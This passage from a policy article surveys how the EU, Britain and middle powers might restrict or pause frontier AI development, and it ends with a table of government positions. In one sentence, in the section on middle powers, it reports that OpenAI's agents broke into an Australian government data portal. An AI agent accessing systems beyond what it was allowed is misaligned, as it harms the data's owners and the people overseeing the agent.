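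1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. It may know this before training ends.
2. The developer tests the model, reduces serious risks, protects it from theft and reports serious incidents.
3. If the Commission needs to know more, it can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts.
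4. Where necessary, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

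This is a binding conditional mechanism with an outside judge, which neither the companies' own policies nor the White House accord provides. Unlike a conditional pause, it does not stop development. If Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, did badly in a European evaluation, the Commission could keep it out of Europe, but the company could still train it in Texas, sell it in Brazil and use it to help build its successor. The Act also does not apply to models that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

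The Commission influences training indirectly, through a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they find its serious risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused. As in the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the Commission can now question how the company applied them.

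The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn a frontier model, so nobody knows how strong its evidence would have to be, how long a decision would take, or whether a company would change how it trains models to satisfy Europe or leave the market instead. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable, but kept developing them.

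### Britain's parliamentarians and its government

By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign by Miotti's group, ControlAI. The campaign's statement warns that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and asks the government for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Someone could sign it while preferring compulsory testing to a moratorium, so the number of signatories overstates support for a halt.

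Lord Hunt and Alex Sobel have gone further. Lord Hunt has called for a British-led moratorium, and Sobel has proposed a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

Hunt argues that Britain has regulated powerful technologies before they fully arrived, and gives the example of in vitro fertilisation. The best evidence for this is probably the limit Parliament set in 1990, which forbids scientists to keep a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Scientists could not come close to that limit until 2016, so for a quarter of a century the law prohibited something nobody could do. A ban on superintelligence would be similar if it were defined as clearly, but counting days is much easier than checking whether a machine has surpassed humans.

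The British government has not endorsed a moratorium. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Britain contributes mainly through technical work. AISI tests frontier models, and Miailhe writes that Britain now manages the network of institutes through which Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and others cooperate. Britain could probably warn other countries about a dangerous model, but it has no law designed to stop one.

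### What middle powers could do

A country without frontier developers can still suffer from their mistakes. For example, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into an Australian government data portal. Australia cannot stop OpenAI from training a model, but it could ban the finished product.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to adopt licensing, liability for companies and their executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and a market ban on companies that do not comply. For most countries, only the market ban would have much effect on a foreign company, and that effect would be weaker in smaller markets. Middle powers can still pass their own laws, as South Korea did with its AI Basic Act. The act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but its maximum fine of 30 million won (about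 $20,000) is too small to matter to a frontier developer.

Countries could have more influence if they set the same conditions. A company might ignore Canada or Singapore alone, but would find it harder to ignore every signatory of the September call along with the whole EU market. The countries would first have to agree on a test and accept one another's results.

Miailhe suggests pooling public research institutes, computing budgets and expertise so that middle powers can build their own frontier systems and take part in verification. The plan would be expensive, since by his figures the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. It could also work against a pause, because a shared laboratory that trains competitive models would be another participant in the race, though one that evaluates models would help enforce a pause.

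Some middle powers have stronger leverage over hardware, notably the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Germany, where its mirror supplier is based. The leaders of both countries signed the September call. If the two governments stopped exports of chipmaking machines, chipmakers everywhere would struggle to expand. But chipmakers could keep using their existing machines, and the United States could retaliate because ASML also depends on American components. Neither government has asked for a pause, and stopping exports to bring one about would be very risky for both countries.

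Writing definitions is a more modest but useful role for middle powers. Miailhe points out that researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole seven weeks after governments had signed the Vienna Convention, so diplomats already had common terms and a place to meet. With AI, the alarming evidence came before any such agreement, and after the Hugging Face break-in governments had no agreed threshold to compare it with and no institution to call a meeting. Middle powers could draft those thresholds before the next incident without waiting for the United States or China.

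### Can governments still stop?

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher in Australia, doubts that governments could agree to stop even then. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he acknowledges that the serious proposal is a conditional slowdown with agreed thresholds and verification. But he argues that states will not agree to it because they associate AI with survival and military advantage. In his view, the United States would not trust a Chinese freeze it could not confirm, and China would not stop while American companies were ahead. He adds that inspectors cannot examine an AI model the way they examine a reactor, because data, algorithms and talent are spread around the world.

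Part of his evidence is that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC still produced advanced chips for a Huawei phone after the United States imposed chip controls. He recommends restraints that each country has reason to keep regardless of what its rivals do, such as crisis hotlines and human control over lethal force.

Hotlines fit that description well, but human control over weapons may not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. If AI does give that advantage, an army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't. Each side would then need to know what the other was doing, and the agreement from Shenzhen would need the same kind of trust as a pause.

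Hunt responds to such doubts by arguing that rivals have agreed on contentious limits before. He cites a nuclear treaty from the 1980s, presumably the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. The nuclear treaty answers Amir's point about trust well. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, so each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. Inspectors could do something similar at chip factories without having to understand what is inside a model.

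These treaties are weaker evidence that states would give up the lead in a technology they consider decisive. The superpowers destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the 1987 treaty, but each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Formal negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade, and AI developers will keep advancing the technology during negotiations that long.

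The 1997 land mine treaty, which Hunt also mentions, is the closest precedent for middle powers acting without the strongest states. The US, Russia and China never joined, but most other countries did, and many destroyed their stockpiles of mines. Finland left in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia, eight months before its leaders launched the September call. A treaty among middle powers can change countries' behaviour even if the great powers don't join, but a member may leave if a powerful neighbour has not accepted the same limits.

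Amir seems right that governments are unwilling to stop now, but wrong that they no longer can. The export controls he mentions, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models, show that officials can act quickly when they decide to, though giving an order to one American company is far easier than agreeing a treaty with China. The obstacle he identifies would shrink if either the American or the Chinese government came to fear AI more than it feared the other.

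No government in the table below is known to have endorsed an outright halt to frontier development. The table lists the Seoul agreement for each government that has not publicly backed anything stronger.

| Government | Strongest measure endorsed | Strongest measure made binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Work on common risk thresholds (Seoul, under Biden); Trump opposes international limits | Export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models |
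| China | Human control of AI, with a dialogue and an incident channel | Security assessments before some public AI services launch |
| European Commission | Mandatory testing and a body to convene states at capability thresholds | Power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and other EU signatories of the September call | The same | The EU's rules |
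| France | Work on common risk thresholds (Seoul) | The EU's rules |
| Britain | Work on common risk thresholds (Seoul) | No law specific to frontier models |
| South Korea | Work on common risk thresholds (Seoul) | Safety duties above 10^26 FLOP, with small fines |
| Japan and India | Work on common risk thresholds (Seoul) | No known limit on frontier training |
| Norway, Australia, Canada, Singapore and other signatories outside the EU | Mandatory testing and a body to convene states at capability thresholds | No known limit on frontier training |
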